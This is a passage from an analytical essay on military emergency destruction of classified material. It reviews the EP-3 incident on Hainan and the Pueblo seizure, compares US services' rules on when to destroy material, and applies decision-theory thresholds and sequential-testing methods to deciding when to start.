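Throwing equipment out was at least as good for secrecy in both cases. The investigators judged that China was very unlikely to find the objects the crew threw out, because they were small and scattered along the flight path. But jettisoning had other drawbacks. Three people had to hold on to the man at the open hatch to stop the airflow from pulling him out. And if the aircraft had somehow reached a friendly base, the crew would have thrown away working equipment unnecessarily.

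Osborn ordered destruction at the same time as he told the crew to prepare to ditch. This was stricter than the rule required for deep water, and it should have covered both ditching and landing. But many of the crew could not hear the order because the damaged aircraft was extremely noisy, the loudspeakers were nearly unintelligible, and their tight helmets muffled sound. Many started destroying things only because they saw others doing so.

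The crew could also talk over an intercom, but only with their helmets plugged into it by cable. Nobody behind the navigator's position plugged in during the destruction, because they needed to move around. They therefore missed the cockpit's discussion about landing at Lingshui, and Osborn did not announce the decision over the loudspeakers.

He did tell the senior evaluator, the officer in charge of intelligence collection, face to face, but the senior evaluator did not pass it on. Many of the crew learned they were landing only when they saw land through a window or heard the wheels come down. Even Vignery, who had been at the controls when the fighter struck, left the cockpit for his ditching station because he assumed they were going into the sea.

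The most important person who did not know about the decision to land on Hainan was the communications evaluator, who was responsible for the material used to intercept foreign communications. Expecting the plane to ditch, this officer decided not to throw the material out and did not check with Osborn or the senior evaluator. Operators had already packed documents into locking leather satchels to jettison them, but they put the satchels in a cabinet instead. Someone stowed an undamaged laptop full of signal-analysis software in the galley. Several people who saw the satchels go into the cabinet thought the satchels should be thrown out of the hatch, but none of them told the evaluator.

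The decision matched the squadron's rule for deep water, but the communications evaluator may not have been thinking of the rule, since nobody consulted the copy of the plan on the aircraft. Pueblo had lost its bags of documents through the same kind of mistake, because the sailors kept them to throw overboard in deep water and the ship never reached any.

One crew member, however, told The Intercept that destruction began only after Osborn had decided to land. If so, it is hard to explain why anyone stowed material for a ditching. The investigators' version, based on interviews with the whole crew, fits better with what the crew did and with Vignery's recollection.

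### Too early and too late on the same flight

While some of the crew put secret material away intact, leaving it for the captor, others destroyed things the aircraft still needed. People in the cockpit hurriedly passed papers back for destruction without sorting them, including the pilots' emergency checklists. Osborn then had to land a crippled aircraft without the written procedures for doing so. The landing succeeded, but the checklists could have mattered a great deal.

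The crew also cut themselves off from headquarters. Just after the collision, an operator tried repeatedly to send "GOING DOWN" over a secure data link. The message never arrived, and the crew could not try again once they had destroyed the communications equipment. Someone then cut the power to the satellite voice radio, which wiped its stored frequencies, and the crew destroyed the paper copies. They were out of radio contact until after they landed.

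The crew restored the secure link because the senior evaluator remembered the frequency and nobody had zeroized that radio's encryption device. If they had erased it with the rest, remembering the frequency would not have been enough. The investigators recommended that future procedures identify which communications equipment to keep intact until the crew no longer needs it.

The crew lost things they still needed to survive the emergency. A false alarm would have caused the same kind of loss, but this was not strictly a false alarm, because China did capture the aircraft.

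In one case, hasty destruction helped leave sensitive material in Chinese hands. A portable recorder held a tape with 45 minutes of Chinese naval communications, some of them enciphered. When the crew's destruction efforts cut the recorder's power, the tape locked inside the drive. China later returned the recorder without the tape.

The two most sensitive computers on the aircraft also survived. One was the laptop in the galley, whose MARTES software helped operators collect and analyse signals. The other was a rugged portable computer with a processor called LUNCHBOX. It could interpret 40 kinds of signal that command centres, radars and weapons around the world use to exchange data, and it held detailed notes on 29 of them.

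The crew tried to destroy the LUNCHBOX computer. A key lock held its hard drive in place, so they threw the whole computer to the floor. To test whether this could have worked, the investigators had people lift a similar computer about five feet and throw it down, once with one drive and four times with another. Both drives survived. The drives in both captured computers came back shattered, and since the crew's efforts could not explain the damage, the investigators concluded that China had copied the drives before breaking them.

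The investigators also tested what happened when someone weighing 180 to 200 pounds stamped on a laptop like the one that held MARTES. The real laptop came back with no visible damage, so the test suggests that they had heard conflicting stories about it. Crew members' memories had become less accurate by the second round of interviews, more than a month after the first. If China had kept the computers, the United States might have known less about what it had lost.

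### Was there enough time?

The investigators found that the crew had time to jettison everything sensitive. They did not give a minute-by-minute account to show this, but the details in their report support the finding. The crew had about 20 minutes between the mayday and the landing, except for the last few, when Osborn told them to strap in. In that time the senior evaluator's group opened a hatch over the wing and threw out documents, data tapes, two laptops and a metal box of cipher keys. The communications group's satchels were already packed and only had to be carried to the hatch.

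Smashing equipment took much longer than throwing it out. The aircraft had no shredder, and its only axe was a dull hatchet about 16 inches long, meant for cutting a way out after a crash. Operators smashed the fragile screens and controls in front of them but left the tougher signal processors behind the screens intact. Erasing the disks might not have been practical either. The Air Force's RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had software for overwriting disks, but it took about three hours. The crew therefore had ample time to throw out portable items but probably not enough to destroy everything else.

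The crew wasted some of that time. The navigator had put most of the cipher keys in the metal box when someone took it from her and used it to batter equipment. It burst open and scattered the keys, and the crew had to pick them up and repack them before the box went out of the hatch.

The crew had about 26 minutes on the ground before they left the aircraft, almost as long as they had spent in the air after the collision, but they made little use of this second chance to destroy material. Armed men surrounded the plane, so nobody could throw anything away unseen, but the crew could still have attacked the two computers or torn up the contents of the satchels. They only tore up loose papers and tapes and scattered the pieces.

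Osborn and the senior evaluator wrongly assumed that the destruction was complete, and neither of them asked the crew or ordered a search. The communications evaluator and several others knew how much was left but did not tell them. Bucher had at least received false assurances that the work was going well, whereas Osborn seems to have relied on the crew's silence. In autumn 2001, months after the investigators had reported, Osborn still told Frontline that the crew had done "a great job" of the destruction.

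He might also have used the time to ask for instructions. The radio link to the Pacific Reconnaissance Operations Center, which coordinated these flights, was working again, but he shut it down without asking for guidance and before senior commanders could come to the radio. He told Frontline that there was no time and that men with AK-47s were pressing him to cut the power. The investigators recorded six to eight men who carried bolt-action rifles and did not point them at the crew. The investigators accepted, however, that he thought the soldiers were losing patience.

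### Training as the main cause

The investigators blamed the loss mainly on poor training. Fifteen of the crew had only heard about emergency destruction in training, and eight reported no training in it. Nobody had practised it alongside another emergency, which is when a crew would be most likely to need it.

The best evidence for this finding is how well the same people carried out the procedures they had practised. They put on parachutes and lined up to jump from an aircraft that had just fallen thousands of feet. "We trained parachute drills about a million times," one of them told The Intercept. Shock and noise affected both the preparations to jump and the destruction of equipment, so neither can fully explain why the first went well and the second badly.

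The way the Navy assembled the crew made matters worse. Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming* notes that the 24 crew members came from two commands. The squadron's people trained in the United States and the communications operators in Japan, and such crews often did not all meet until their first mission. The destruction effort on 1 April broke down along the same division. The senior evaluator concentrated on the squadron's own radar intelligence and cipher material and left the communications material to the communications evaluator. The senior evaluator also swung the axe and threw things out of the hatch himself, so he could not see what was happening elsewhere in the cabin.

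More practice would not have been enough without a better rule. A crew drilled in the squadron's plan would have learned to leave classified material aboard when ditching in deep water, and would still have depended on hearing that the destination had changed. The investigators partly addressed this by recommending drills in which emergencies overlap and the usual means of communication fail. A simpler instruction, to throw out portable classified material whenever the aircraft might not get home, would have depended less on everyone hearing about the change.

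### What China gained and what the landing saved

The investigators rated the loss of tactical signals intelligence as medium, meaning significant damage that could be recovered from with a concerted effort. They rated the overall damage to American signals intelligence against China as low, because the aircraft carried nothing about the satellites and secret programmes that supply much of it. Both ratings assumed the worst case, that China would exploit everything it found.

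Cryptography received a low rating partly because the crew had jettisoned about 95 percent of the keys and codebooks. They tore up the rest by hand, but American experts were able to reassemble key tape torn in the same way. China might therefore have read some US military messages from 31 March and 1 April if it had recorded them. Those two days were a weekend, and the messages at risk were low-level reports that soon went out of date. The cipher devices themselves were hardly secret by then, because parts of one model had appeared on internet auction sites.

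The medium rating came mostly from the communications group's computers and papers. They showed, for example, that the United States could pick up signals from Chinese submarines and match them to individual vessels. The radar specialists had done only somewhat better at disposing of their material. The investigators wrote in their summary that the crew jettisoned most of the radar intelligence, but reported in their detailed findings that China got most of the classified documents on it, along with a laptop listing radar sites worldwide.

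By July 2001 the NSA had not seen China or any other country change its communications in response to the capture. The intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson pointed out to The Intercept that this was too early to judge the damage. Without a complete inventory, nobody knew everything China had captured. In 2010 the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in the New Yorker that American officials had discovered a much more serious loss in late 2008, when they picked up signs that China was reading messages about US naval movements. The Intercept notes that Hersh did not explain why anyone linked this to the EP-3, so his account is a weak reason to revise the ratings.

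The landing led to these losses, but all 24 people aboard survived uninjured. Ditching would have sunk the computers and documents, but investigators estimated that it would probably have destroyed the aircraft on impact. The United States could recover from the losses with effort, so preventing them does not seem worth risking the crew's lives. Osborn could not have compared the two precisely, because he did not know how much top-secret communications material the crew had brought aboard. He was also lucky that the aircraft was two weeks away from an upgrade and much of its equipment was old.

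Osborn could have saved the crew by landing at Lingshui and still left China with much less to learn, if they had thrown the satchels and the two computers out of the hatch on the way. Everything that the investigators rated as medium damage was on paper or on a portable computer, and the equipment bolted into the aircraft was mostly old or commercially available.

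## What do military rules say about when to start?

American rules for cipher keys and other classified material largely leave the decision to start complete destruction to the commander's judgement. They also include measures that make the exact timing less important. Units should hold little sensitive material to begin with, destroy what they don't need while the threat is still uncertain, and then destroy the rest in a fixed order, so that if time runs out, the captor gets the less harmful items.

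The most detailed rules are in the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), a manual that also covers the Marine Corps and Coast Guard. The Department of the Navy (2019) cited it in its information security policy. Navy Reserve Forces Command's *Emergency Action Plan for Classified Material and Communications Security Material* (2024), which covers a vault at a headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, cites a different manual, so the Navy may have replaced the 2017 one.

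### Secure, remove or destroy

The Navy manual allows units to lock up, remove or destroy the material in an emergency. The Defense Department's security checklist of 17 June 2026, which appears in STIG Viewer's *Classified Emergency Destruction Plans* (2026), requires plans to cover all three options.

The choice depends partly on whether anyone is likely to want the material. In a fire, the Norfolk staff may shut the vault door and let the contents burn if they can't safely save them. In a riot or an attack, they must assume that someone wants what is inside.

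Navy Reserve Forces Command treats destruction as a last resort. However, the U.S. Navy normally prefers to destroy cryptographic keys rather than evacuate them, except in cases such as an urgent need to restore secure communications at a new site. This is probably because the Navy can replace destroyed keys and an enemy might capture keys in transit. The U.S. Army's *Emergency Plan*, a sample for units in Europe dated 1 November 1996, covers the risk of capture in transit. If attackers are about to capture a truck carrying the material, the escort must destroy it by any means available, including setting fire to the fuel tanks.

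### Precautionary destruction comes first

The U.S. Navy tells units to start precautionary destruction or evacuation "as emergency situations develop". Units then notify the authorities, who can begin planning replacements. According to Navy Reserve Forces Command, the main benefit of precautionary destruction is that a unit about to be overrun can destroy the rest of its material fairly quickly. The commander can therefore wait longer before giving up the material that the unit is using.

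A unit that acts on a false alarm at this stage loses some spare keys and manuals. The services seem to differ on how many spare keys a unit should keep. The Navy's precautionary list includes keys for use one or two months ahead, while the Army's sample plan appears to let a unit keep about 60 days' worth.

### What to destroy first

For complete destruction, the Norfolk plan sets this order:

1. Superseded and current keys, including those stored in cipher machines, key loaders and secure phones
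2. Maintenance manuals for cipher equipment, or at least their sensitive pages
3. Classified general guidance on communications security
4. Classified parts of cipher equipment
5. The remaining maintenance manuals and classified operating instructions
6. Any other classified cryptographic material

Superseded keys are those whose period of use has ended. They also come first on the precautionary list, because an enemy could use them to read messages it has already recorded, and the unit loses nothing by destroying them even if the alarm is false. Current keys are just as dangerous in enemy hands, but destroying them cuts off secure communications. When a unit has enough people to follow a longer list, the U.S. Navy puts superseded keys ahead of current ones.

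That longer list leaves equipment until last, after keys and documents. Cipher machines are slow to destroy, as Pueblo's crew found, and designers expect an enemy to get hold of some eventually. The Navy concedes that units in the field usually can't guarantee that nobody could work out a machine's design from what is left. It asks them to make the machine unusable and beyond repair, and lets them leave the unclassified chassis alone. Ranking items by the harm prevented per minute of work would give a similar order. But a captor may already have another source of keys, as the Walker spy ring showed.

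Future keys come second in the Navy's precautionary list but last in its complete-destruction list for units short of people or tools, presumably because the authorities can cancel a key before anyone uses it. Destroying future keys is easy when a unit has days to spare, but if it has only ten minutes, it should destroy other material instead.

The rules are also meant to speed up destruction. The Navy tells units to cut the top left corner off each sensitive page of a manual in advance, which removes the page's first binder hole. In an emergency, someone opens the binder, pushes a rod through that hole in the other pages and shakes the manual until the sensitive pages fall out. The Norfolk staff can erase keys in electronic devices by holding down a button for a few seconds before they use the sledgehammer. The U.S. Army adds that destroying one item completely is better than partly destroying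 several.

### What counts as a trigger

The plans use different triggers for the two kinds of destruction.

| Plan | Precautionary destruction | Complete destruction |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Army, 1 November 1996 | An emergency is possible | Capture is "inevitable" or evacuation is impossible |
| U.S. Navy, 7 June 2017 | An emergency is developing | Attackers are likely to overrun the site, a ship is in imminent danger of capture, or an aircraft is coming down over hostile territory |
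| Navy Reserve Forces Command, 15 February 2024 | Hostile action is "probable", one to several days away | Hostile action is "imminent" |
| Marine Corps, undated | No separate trigger | Hostile action occurs and an authorised official decides to destroy |

The Marine Corps entry comes from the *Emergency Action Plan (EAP)* for the Marine Corps air station at Beaufort, South Carolina. The plan is undated but covers some of the same devices as the 2024 Norfolk plan. It ties the station's response to Force Protection Conditions, the military's scale of alert against attack. At levels Bravo, Charlie and Delta, staff lock up classified material or prepare to move it, but no level automatically triggers its destruction.

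Tying destruction to a threat level can help because the people who set the level may have intelligence that the unit lacks. But the level can be wrong, and it usually describes a whole base or region. The Navy rated Pueblo's mission as "minimal risk", so a trigger based on that rating would not have led Bucher to destroy anything.

The Army's word "inevitable" sets too high a standard if a commander takes it literally, because by the time capture is certain, there is probably too little time left to finish the destruction. The U.S. Navy has a better rule for a site that cannot hold off attackers. Once there is warning of hostile intent, the staff must stop secure communications early enough to finish destruction. On Pueblo, that would have meant closing the teletype link sooner. But to follow the rule, the staff need to estimate how long they have and how long destruction will take.

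The trigger for aircraft is more concrete, because it depends on where the aircraft is likely to come down:

- Over friendly territory, the crew zeroizes the cipher equipment and keeps everything aboard.
- Over water, the crew zeroizes the equipment, tears up the keys and scatters them, and if possible smashes and scatters the equipment's classified parts.
- Over hostile territory, the crew does the same and must make "all reasonable efforts" to destroy those parts.

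All three cases begin with zeroization, so a crew can start before it knows where it will land. That would have suited the EP-3 crew better than their squadron's 6,000-foot rule. But these instructions make no exception for a secure radio the crew still needs. They also cover only cryptographic material, so they would not have applied to the laptop full of signal-analysis software.

Under the Navy's instructions for ships, a crew in imminent danger of capture destroys what it can and throws the rest overboard, with paper in weighted bags. The instructions set no minimum depth, which makes them simpler than the regulation Pueblo's sailors were following when they saved their bags for deep water.

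### Who may give the order

The U.S. Army has the clearest rule for when the commander can't be reached. It lists six people, in order, who may put its plan into effect, from the battalion commander down to the "senior member present", so someone always has the authority to act.

Navy Reserve Forces Command's plan is less clear about whether staff need an order to start. If the commander is absent, the next officer in the chain of command may declare an emergency. The commander, or the staff officer responsible for cryptographic material, "will authorize" the vault's managers to start "without awaiting specific orders". That could be a standing permission or one that must still be given on the day. Other parts of the plan suggest the second reading. Outside working hours, duty staff must contact the commander for guidance, and other people with access may carry out the destruction only after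 the commander or the cryptographic staff officer has authorised it.

At Beaufort, the commanding officer, the security manager or the manager of cryptographic material can order complete destruction. The U.S. Marine Corps lets the senior Marine present act in a natural disaster but does not extend that authority to destruction during an attack.

Letting more people order destruction makes it less likely that equipment will be captured intact, because nobody has to wait for one particular person to decide. It may also cause more false alarms, since a junior sailor on night duty probably knows less about the threat than the commander does. Letting junior staff order only precautionary destruction would avoid much of this problem, because a mistake would do little harm. The Army comes close to this by requiring precautionary destruction on weaker evidence, but it gives the same six people authority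 over both kinds of destruction.

Ships and aircraft need their own rules for when to start destroying sensitive material. The U.S. Navy says that a detachment operating independently, such as an aircraft crew, should have its own emergency plan. It also says that the person who best understands the material should write the plan and the commanding officer should approve it. That approval is a weak check if the commanding officer, like Bucher, lacks the clearance to know what the material is.

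### A short uprising near a station

The U.S. Navy gives the example of a civil uprising near a small station that has a vault of keys, several encryption devices and their manuals. It describes what staff could do if they expect the uprising to be short and plan to leave only temporarily. The table combines this example with the threat stages that Navy Reserve Forces Command uses.

| Situation | What the staff destroy | What they can still use |
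|---|---|---|
| Protests in the town pose a potential threat | Superseded keys, plus spare keys and papers they don't need for current work, unless they transfer them elsewhere | Everything needed for current work |
| An attack is probable within days | Any remaining keys for the next month or two, and non-essential manuals | Current keys and all the equipment |
| They leave for a short time | Any superseded keys that remain | Current and future keys, which they take with them, and the equipment once they return |
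| Attackers are about to overrun the station | Current keys, the remaining manuals and the classified parts of the equipment | No secure communications until replacements arrive |

Before leaving for a short time, the staff remove the classified parts from the cipher machines and lock them in approved containers with the other classified material. They lock the doors and check everything against an inventory when they come back. If the uprising has ended by then, they can put the parts back, load the keys and resume work.

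Someone has to judge correctly that the uprising will be short, because in a long one the rioters would have time to open the containers. The two sets of rules also conflict over future keys, and the same crowd outside the gate could justify applying either set. The staff destroy the keys for the coming months if the commander decides that an attack is probable, but take them along if the commander expects a brief disturbance.

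### Recognising the next stage

None of these plans specifies what evidence should move a unit from one stage to the next. Navy Reserve Forces Command describes the source of a "probable" threat as the "probability of hostile attack", which only repeats the word. Beaufort's plan is somewhat more specific. It moves to Charlie after an attack in the commander's area of interest or when intelligence suggests that one is likely, though staff still have to decide what counts as likely.

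One argument for not defining exactly when to start destruction is that nobody can list every sign of an attack in advance, and an enemy who knew the list could avoid those signs or fake them to make a unit destroy its own equipment. But vague rules also leave the commander to take the blame afterwards. When the North Koreans threatened to fire on Pueblo, an officer could reasonably have called the danger potential, probable or imminent.

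The stages also require more warning than a ship or aircraft may get. The Norfolk plan allows one to several days for precautionary destruction, but Pueblo's crew had a few hours and the EP-3's had minutes. For crews like these, most precautionary destruction has to happen before departure. The U.S. Navy requires units to hold only the minimum cryptographic material and to destroy the excess routinely, and this probably protects a ship more than any threat stage does.

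Some of the plans' other requirements use up the time margin. Norfolk staff must take a full inventory both before and after destruction, and the U.S. Army has two people write a list before complete destruction begins. Such a list would have removed much of the NSA's uncertainty about Pueblo's keys. But writing it only when attackers are close takes time needed for destruction, so a unit should keep an up-to-date list that it can tick off.

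Staff at Norfolk must also put their own safety first. Before they begin, someone reads aloud from a card that they must not endanger lives "for the sole sake of destruction". The rule is sensible, but a commander who waits for gunfire may have to stop the destruction almost as soon as it starts.

Inspections are unlikely to reveal a poor trigger for destruction. Under the December 2025 Defense Department checklist, in STIG Viewer's *Classified Emergency Destruction Plans* (2025), inspectors check that a site has a plan and that staff can easily find it, but not what would start the destruction. The requirement does not apply to field or mobile environments.

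Drills could show how long destruction takes. The U.S. Navy requires one drill a year, recommends one every quarter, and tells units to change their plans if the results show they need to. But the form Navy Reserve Forces Command uses to record its drills has columns only for the date and the name of the person in charge, not for how long the work took.

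## How can the right moment be calculated?

Military plans leave the commander to judge when capture has become "probable" or "imminent". Decision theory can replace those words with numbers if someone can estimate how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Take a person who must decide now, with no chance to wait, whether to destroy one item. Let p be the probability that an adversary will capture it, L the loss if the adversary takes it intact, and M the loss from destroying it needlessly. Destroying the item risks a false alarm, so the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is (1 − p) × M. Keeping it risks a missed capture, with an expected loss of p × L. Destruction is the better choice when (1 − p) × M is smaller than p × L, which rearranges to:

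p > M / (M + L)

Suppose a missed capture would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so L = 20M. The threshold is then 1/21, so the person should destroy the item once the probability of capture exceeds about 5 percent, even though capture is still unlikely.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applies this reasoning to computer programs that classify cases when some mistakes are worse than others. In one example, a bank is right to refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Doctors use the same threshold to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer and write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with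 M gives the formula above.

Most decisions to destroy under a 5 percent threshold will be false alarms, about 20 of every 21 if p is only just above the threshold each time. Officials who order hurricane evacuations have the same problem. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* modelled storm tracks and found that officials who want at most a 10 percent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76 percent of evacuations will be false alarms.

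The formula also works in reverse, since a commander who waits to be 95 percent sure of capture is acting as if a false alarm were 19 times worse than a missed capture. Taken literally, the word "inevitable" in the U.S. Army's sample plan implies a ratio at least that high.

L should leave out anything the owner would lose whether or not the crew destroyed the equipment. If the adversary takes the ship, the owner loses the cipher machine either way, so the price of a new one belongs in M but not in L. Counting it in L is the kind of mistake that Elkan warns people easily make when they measure different losses from different starting points.

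### When there is time for only part of the job

A crew that starts late may prevent only part of the harm. Let f be the fraction it can still prevent. If capture follows, destruction now saves fL instead of L, and the threshold becomes:

p > M / (M + fL)

With L = 20M and f = 0.2, the threshold rises from about 5 percent to 20 percent.

Waiting therefore has two opposing effects. If a capture is coming, waiting usually brings evidence that raises p. But once there is too little time to finish, waiting also lowers f, which raises the threshold that p has to pass. The table shows this for an imaginary crew that needs 60 minutes to destroy everything, again with L = 20M. It assumes that each minute of work prevents the same amount of harm.

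| Minutes until capture | Harm the crew can still prevent | Destroy if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | All of it | 5% |
| 30 | Half | 9% |
| 12 | A fifth | 20% |
| 3 | A twentieth | 50% |

Destroying the items whose capture would do the most harm first slows this rise. If the first 12 minutes of destruction prevented 80 percent of the harm, the threshold with 12 minutes left would be only about 6 percent.

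The formula also assumes that the crew suffers the whole loss M as soon as destruction begins. This is roughly true of a cipher machine, because the first few blows can end secure communications while leaving circuit boards for the captor to study. Documents, however, are lost gradually. If a crew has time to burn only a fifth of a stack, it also loses only a fifth of the documents if the alarm is false. M therefore shrinks along with the harm prevented, so the threshold stays at 5 percent and being late is a poor reason not to burn paper.

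Some costs arise whether or not capture follows, such as the danger to sailors who burn documents under fire. If K is the size of such a cost, the threshold becomes:

p > (M + K) / (M + fL)

Once K exceeds fL, the threshold is above 100 percent and no evidence can justify the work. If K is zero, the threshold never reaches 100 percent, and a crew certain of capture should keep destroying things until the last moment.

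Kim and Bickel's *Roads or Radar* shows how this happens in a model of hurricane evacuation, where officials pay for the evacuation whether or not the storm hits. In their example, the storm arrives after 30 stages and would cause damage worth five times the cost of an evacuation. The probability of a hit must be at least 21 percent at stage 1 for evacuating to be better than doing nothing, and this threshold rises to 86 percent by stage 23. Soon afterwards an evacuation would cost more than it could save, so the best choice is to ignore the storm however likely it is to hit.

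### A threshold for each item

A ship carries many sensitive items, and each has its own threshold. The losses below are illustrative and use an arbitrary unit.

| Item | M | L | f | Destroy if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded keys | 0 | 50 | 1 | 0% |
| Spare manuals | 1 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Current keys | 10 | 90 | 1 | 10% |
| Cipher machine in use | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 50% |

As the threat grows, p passes these thresholds one after another, which gives the crew a priority order. This order resembles the one in the Navy's rules, where precautionary destruction covers items with a low M. Superseded keys have a threshold of zero, so the crew can destroy them without evidence of a threat.

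When p is already above several thresholds and time is short, the crew should instead start with whatever prevents the most harm per minute. For example, superseded keys on paper might take half an hour to burn, while a sailor could erase the current keys from a device in five seconds. With boarders alongside, the sailor should erase the current keys first, even though the crew should have burned the old ones long before.

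Separate thresholds also assume that the harm from one item's capture doesn't depend on what happens to the others. But destroying a cipher machine's keys lowers the machine's L, unless the captor can get the keys elsewhere.

### The value of waiting

So far the choice has been between destroying the equipment now and never destroying it. A crew with a positive time margin can also wait for more evidence and still finish in time.

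Suppose, again for illustration, that p is 10 percent and L = 20M. In a few minutes the crew will see whether the other ship lowers a boat. A ship that intends to seize them would lower one 95 percent of the time, and a ship that is only harassing them would lower one 10 percent of the time.

| What the crew does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never destroys | 2M |
| Destroys now | 0.9M |
| Waits, then destroys everything if it sees a boat | 0.19M |
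| Waits too long, then can prevent only a fifth of the harm if it sees a boat | 1.71M |

Under the basic formula, the crew should destroy the equipment now, because 10 percent is above the 5 percent threshold. But if the crew would still have enough time to destroy it later, waiting reduces the expected loss by almost four-fifths. If waiting uses up that time, it nearly doubles the expected loss. The two choices have the same expected loss if the crew can still prevent about 63 percent of the harm after seeing the boat.

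Waiting has value only if the evidence could change the decision. If the crew already thought capture was 90 percent likely, seeing no boat would lower the probability only to about 33 percent. The crew would still destroy everything, so it would have no reason to wait.

Once the time margin reaches zero, a crew might still risk a short delay if decisive evidence is about to arrive. Otherwise it has to decide based on what it already knows.

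Statisticians have reached similar results for deadlines in general. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) considers a test that earns the same reward for rejecting the starting assumption, here that the ship is safe, at any time up to a fixed deadline. When the observations follow a bell curve, the best such test never rejects the assumption before the deadline. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, add a small cost for each moment of delay and a larger one for missing the deadline. They prove that the best policy is to keep observing while the probability lies between two limits, which move closer together over time until they meet. The observer then has to choose whichever answer looks more likely. This result holds for fixed deadlines and for many kinds of uncertain ones.

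These results and the formula for unfinished destruction together give the probability needed to justify starting destruction at any given time. That probability is high while the crew has time to spare, falls to M / (M + L) as the margin runs out, then rises again because the crew can save less. A crew should therefore be most willing to act on weak evidence when its time margin reaches zero.

In practice nobody knows the exact deadline. The crew is also still trying to find out whether the other ship is hostile or only harassing them, and if it is only harassing them, there is no deadline. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) studies a similar problem, in which an observer must work out whether a reward is worth claiming before it disappears, and the time available depends on the reward's value. For emergency destruction, the crew should calculate its margin assuming the other ship is hostile.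 Averaging in harmless encounters would make the margin look longer than it is in a hostile one.

Taking future evidence into account may improve the decision only slightly. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) compared officials who plan for future forecasts with officials who apply a threshold to each forecast as it arrives. In examples for Norfolk and Galveston, planning ahead reduced expected costs by up to 8 percent. The gain for a ship's crew could be larger or smaller, depending on how much its evidence improves before it runs out of time to act.

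### Slow and fast destruction

Faster destruction lets a crew learn more before it has to apply the basic threshold, M / (M + L), but doesn't change the threshold.

Suppose one ship needs four hours to destroy its secrets and another can erase them in under a second. Suppose also that 6 of every 100 approaches by a foreign vessel end in capture, always within four hours, and that L = 20M. The slow ship's crew must decide as soon as a vessel approaches. At that point p is 6 percent, just above the threshold, so the crew destroys everything on all 100 occasions, 94 of them unnecessarily.

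The fast ship can wait until someone forces the cipher room door. Suppose this happens in all six captures and once for some harmless reason. Once the door is forced, p is six in seven, or about 86 percent. The crew has only one false alarm in 100 approaches, so its losses from false alarms fall from 94M to M, and it misses no captures.

Fast erasure therefore allows a trigger that requires stronger evidence. The slow ship can't wait until the door is forced, because almost everything would still be intact at that point.

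Research on hurricanes supports this. When Kim and Bickel doubled the speed of evacuation in a version of their model, officials could wait for information until stage 22 instead of stage 18. The first increases in speed brought most of the benefit. Kim and Bickel also note that instant evacuation would be worth as much as a perfect forecast, because officials could wait until they knew where the storm was going. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, examined real forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that in some regions where officials must decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour reduction in that lead time can cut the false alarm rate by more than 10 percent.

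A device that erases itself has to finish before an intruder can stop the erasure, which may be well before the intruder can read the memory. Even an erasure that takes less than a second will fail if someone has already cut the power it needs.

### Adding up the evidence

A crew rarely gets one decisive observation like the forced door. More often it sees a series of weak signs and has to judge what they mean together. One way to combine them is to estimate each sign's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sign would be if a capture were coming than if it were not. A ratio of 4 multiplies the odds of capture by 4, and a ratio of 1/2 halves them.

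In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) turned this into a rule for when to stop collecting evidence. The observer multiplies the ratios together as they arrive and stops when the product reaches an upper or a lower limit. If a crew accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 1 percent chance of missing a real threat, it should act when the evidence favours capture by about 20 to 1, and can stand down when the evidence favours a harmless encounter by about 95 to 1. The worse a missed capture would be, the stronger the evidence the crew needs before standing down. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

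Wald's test assumes that the other side's intention stays the same. But an encounter can begin as harassment and turn into a seizure, for example when the other captain receives new orders. Spotting such a switch soon after it happens is a problem statisticians call quickest change detection. Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, developed the best solution for cases where the observer knows how likely a change is at each step. After every reading, the observer updates the probability that the change has already happened, and raises the alarm when that probability passes a limit. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that the limit depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with each further step of delay.

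In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a simpler method that doesn't require an estimate of how likely a change is. The observer adds up the natural logarithms of the likelihood ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. The reset keeps a long quiet period from pushing the total so low that it hides a new threat.

Suppose a lookout records every five minutes whether the other ship's behaviour is calm or alarming. In each interval, the other ship has a 1 percent chance of deciding to seize the lookout's ship. Its behaviour is alarming in one of every seven intervals while it is only harassing, and in four of every seven once it has decided on a seizure. An alarming reading therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a calm one has a ratio of one half.

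| Reading | Shiryaev's probability of a seizure | Page's total |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5% | 0 |
| Alarming | 5.7% | 1.4 |
| Alarming | 22% | 2.8 |
| Alarming | 54% | 4.2 |

Before the second reading, the probability rises from 0.5 to 1.5 percent because the other ship's commander may just have changed plans. The second reading is alarming and multiplies the odds by four, from about 1 in 66 to 1 in 16, which gives a probability of 5.7 percent. With L = 20M, a crew whose time margin has almost run out should start now. A crew that can prevent only a fifth of the harm has a threshold of 20 percent and should start after the third reading.

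The limit for Page's total depends on how often the crew can tolerate false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee give a safe choice, the natural logarithm of the average number of readings wanted between false alarms. For an average of no more than one false alarm a day, the limit is about 5.7, which the total reaches after five alarming readings in a row, or 25 minutes. For one a year, the limit is about 11.6, which takes nine such readings, or 45 minutes.

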